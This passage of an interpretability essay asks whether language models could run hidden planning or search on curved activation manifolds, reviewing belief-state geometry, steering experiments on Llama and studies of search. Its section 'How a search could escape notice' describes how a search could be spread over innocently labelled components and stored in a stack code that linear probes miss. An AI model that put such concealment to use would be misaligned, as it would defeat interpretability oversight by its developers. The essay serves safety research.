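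Activations for different means formed one smooth curve, and activations for different standard deviations formed another, at right angles to the first. But Sarfati and colleagues couldn't rebuild the surface for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by summing the two curves, so a researcher who had mapped each curve separately would still not know the whole structure.

They also watched the model change its estimate. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the list switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value.

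To change the estimate directly, the researchers moved last-layer activations from the point for 300 towards the point for 700. As with the weekdays, following the curve worked better than moving in a straight line, which spread the predictions far too widely at a mean of 500. They also trained a linear probe for each of several means. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 distorted the predictions too. Moving smoothly from one probe's direction to the next preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

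So no single straight direction changes the mean without changing something else. However, the model also makes wide predictions without intervention, after a sudden switch. Because these interventions change the last layer, they test how Llama turns its estimate into output and reveal little about how it computes that estimate. The smooth steering of weekdays near the output had the same limitation.

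The experiments also used only numbers, and belief states are harder to establish in ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among SAE features of large language models. Only one group of features had support from both prediction and intervention. The paper also warns that tiling can imitate a belief state, because several features that each cover one range of an ordinary variable may together look like the corners of a triangle.

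### From tracking beliefs to searching for actions

A network that updates a belief repeats the same calculation for every token. It doesn't compare alternatives or need an objective, so it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

Adding a decision requires little extra computation. Suppose the network has the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) and can bet on one hidden state. A correct bet on state 1 pays 3, and a correct bet on either of the others pays 1. The expected payoffs are 1.08, 0.59 and 0.05, so the network should bet on state 1, although state 2 is more likely. Each expected payoff is a linear function of the belief, and the network only has to pick the largest, which is at most a borderline case of search.

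Planning is harder. If an agent makes three moves in a row with three options each, there are 27 plans. A belief state provides the starting point, but the network still has to generate plans, use a model to predict where each one leads, score the outcomes against an objective, and remember the best plan so far. It may do this for one plan at a time or for many at once.

Strictly speaking, search can't reside in a manifold, because a manifold holds the value of a variable and the network's weights carry out the steps. In Llama, for example, neurons add numbers that the model represents on a circle. The relocation argument is more plausible in a weaker form, in which a search stores its variables on curved structures and distributes its steps over many components.

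### How a search could escape notice

Known mechanisms make the weaker form credible. Eleven attention heads in Haiku count characters together, and the eight simply labelled neurons in the clock example give the precise time only in combination. Each part of a search built this way could have an innocuous label.

An inseparable code might suit a search even better than a circle would. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to try another. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) points out that the method needs a stack (a list in which the newest entry comes off first) and a model of which states can follow each state.

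A variant of the onion code would work as a stack. To add an item, the network multiplies everything already stored by 0.4 and adds the new item's vector at full size. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), adding A and then B gives (0.4, 1). B has the larger entry, so it is on top. To remove B, the network subtracts B's vector, which leaves (0.4, 0), and multiplies by 2.5 to restore (1, 0), with A on top. Linear probes would have trouble with the items further down, for the same reason they miss the later tokens in an onion code.

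This is only a possibility. Each additional item has to be stored 2.5 times more finely, which limits how many items a stack can hold. The recurrent networks that learned an onion code stored up to nine tokens and only had to repeat them in order. A stack would also provide only the memory for a search, not the parts that generate and score plans.

### Few dimensions, simple contents

The known manifolds span few dimensions and have limited precision. A weekday circle takes up little more than a plane, Haiku's character count mostly fits in six dimensions, and the Mess3 triangle needs two. Readings of the character count are typically off by about five characters, so its 150 values amount to roughly 15 clearly distinct positions, or about four bits. That is too little for one such curve to hold 27 plans and their scores.

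But a network could use many curves, or reuse the same ones for successive plans. Shai and colleagues also note that for a realistic board game, an exact belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress it. Limited capacity therefore makes it unlikely that one manifold holds everything a search needs, but it doesn't rule out a search that uses several.

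The contents are simple too. Researchers have found dates, ages, temperatures, colours, counts and probabilities on manifolds. These are all quantities or ordered categories, not plans, objectives or lists of options. This is the best evidence against the relocation argument, but it depends on what researchers looked for. Most of these studies began with a variable that someone could name and measure, so they could have missed something like a half-finished search, which might have no obvious name.

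Searches that don't start from a known concept at least partly avoid this bias. Engels and colleagues searched this way by grouping SAE directions, and write that it is "unclear why we did not find more interpretable multi-dimensional features." They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that their grouping method may have been too weak, or that there may not be many such features.

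Newer evidence favours the explanation that the method was too weak. Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions by when they were active and recovered several manifolds without labels, including the unexpected one for measurement uncertainty. They now describe manifolds as ubiquitous in language models. Language models evidently contain more manifolds than the first search suggested, but the additional ones also hold quantities.

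Researchers can also trace the weights that read and write these structures, as they have for the attention heads that compare character counts with line widths and for the 28 neurons that perform addition in Llama. If a search used curved variables, its steps would have to pass through weights like these. But finding these weights took a great deal of work even for tasks whose correct algorithm was easy to state, and researchers looking for an unknown search wouldn't have a known algorithm to guide them.

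### What studies of search have found

A limited literature search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reported planning or search in the curved representations of a trained network. Several papers on related questions show what is missing.

Two papers show that transformers can, in principle, carry out search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies weights with which a transformer performs a randomised depth-first search. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer can reproduce each step of several search methods. This transformer receives the record of earlier steps as tokens, so it doesn't have to keep it in its activations. It also omits the rescaling of activations and uses a simpler version of attention.

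In *Planning with Transformers*, a language model performs depth-first search in its written output, listing the states to add to the stack at each step. Anyone can read this search, so it poses a different problem from a search inside the activations.

Engineers have also built systems that search through internal vectors. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, covers such planning methods, including some that use the geometry of a manifold to guide the search. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier pointed to TreeQN, a game-playing agent designed to search a tree of internal representations, and suggested that a network might learn a similar algorithm without being designed to. These systems make it plausible that search can operate on curved representations, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such search.

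The lack of reports is only weak evidence that networks never search in this way. Most studies of feature manifolds use tasks with dates, counts or colours, and a network can solve those tasks without searching.
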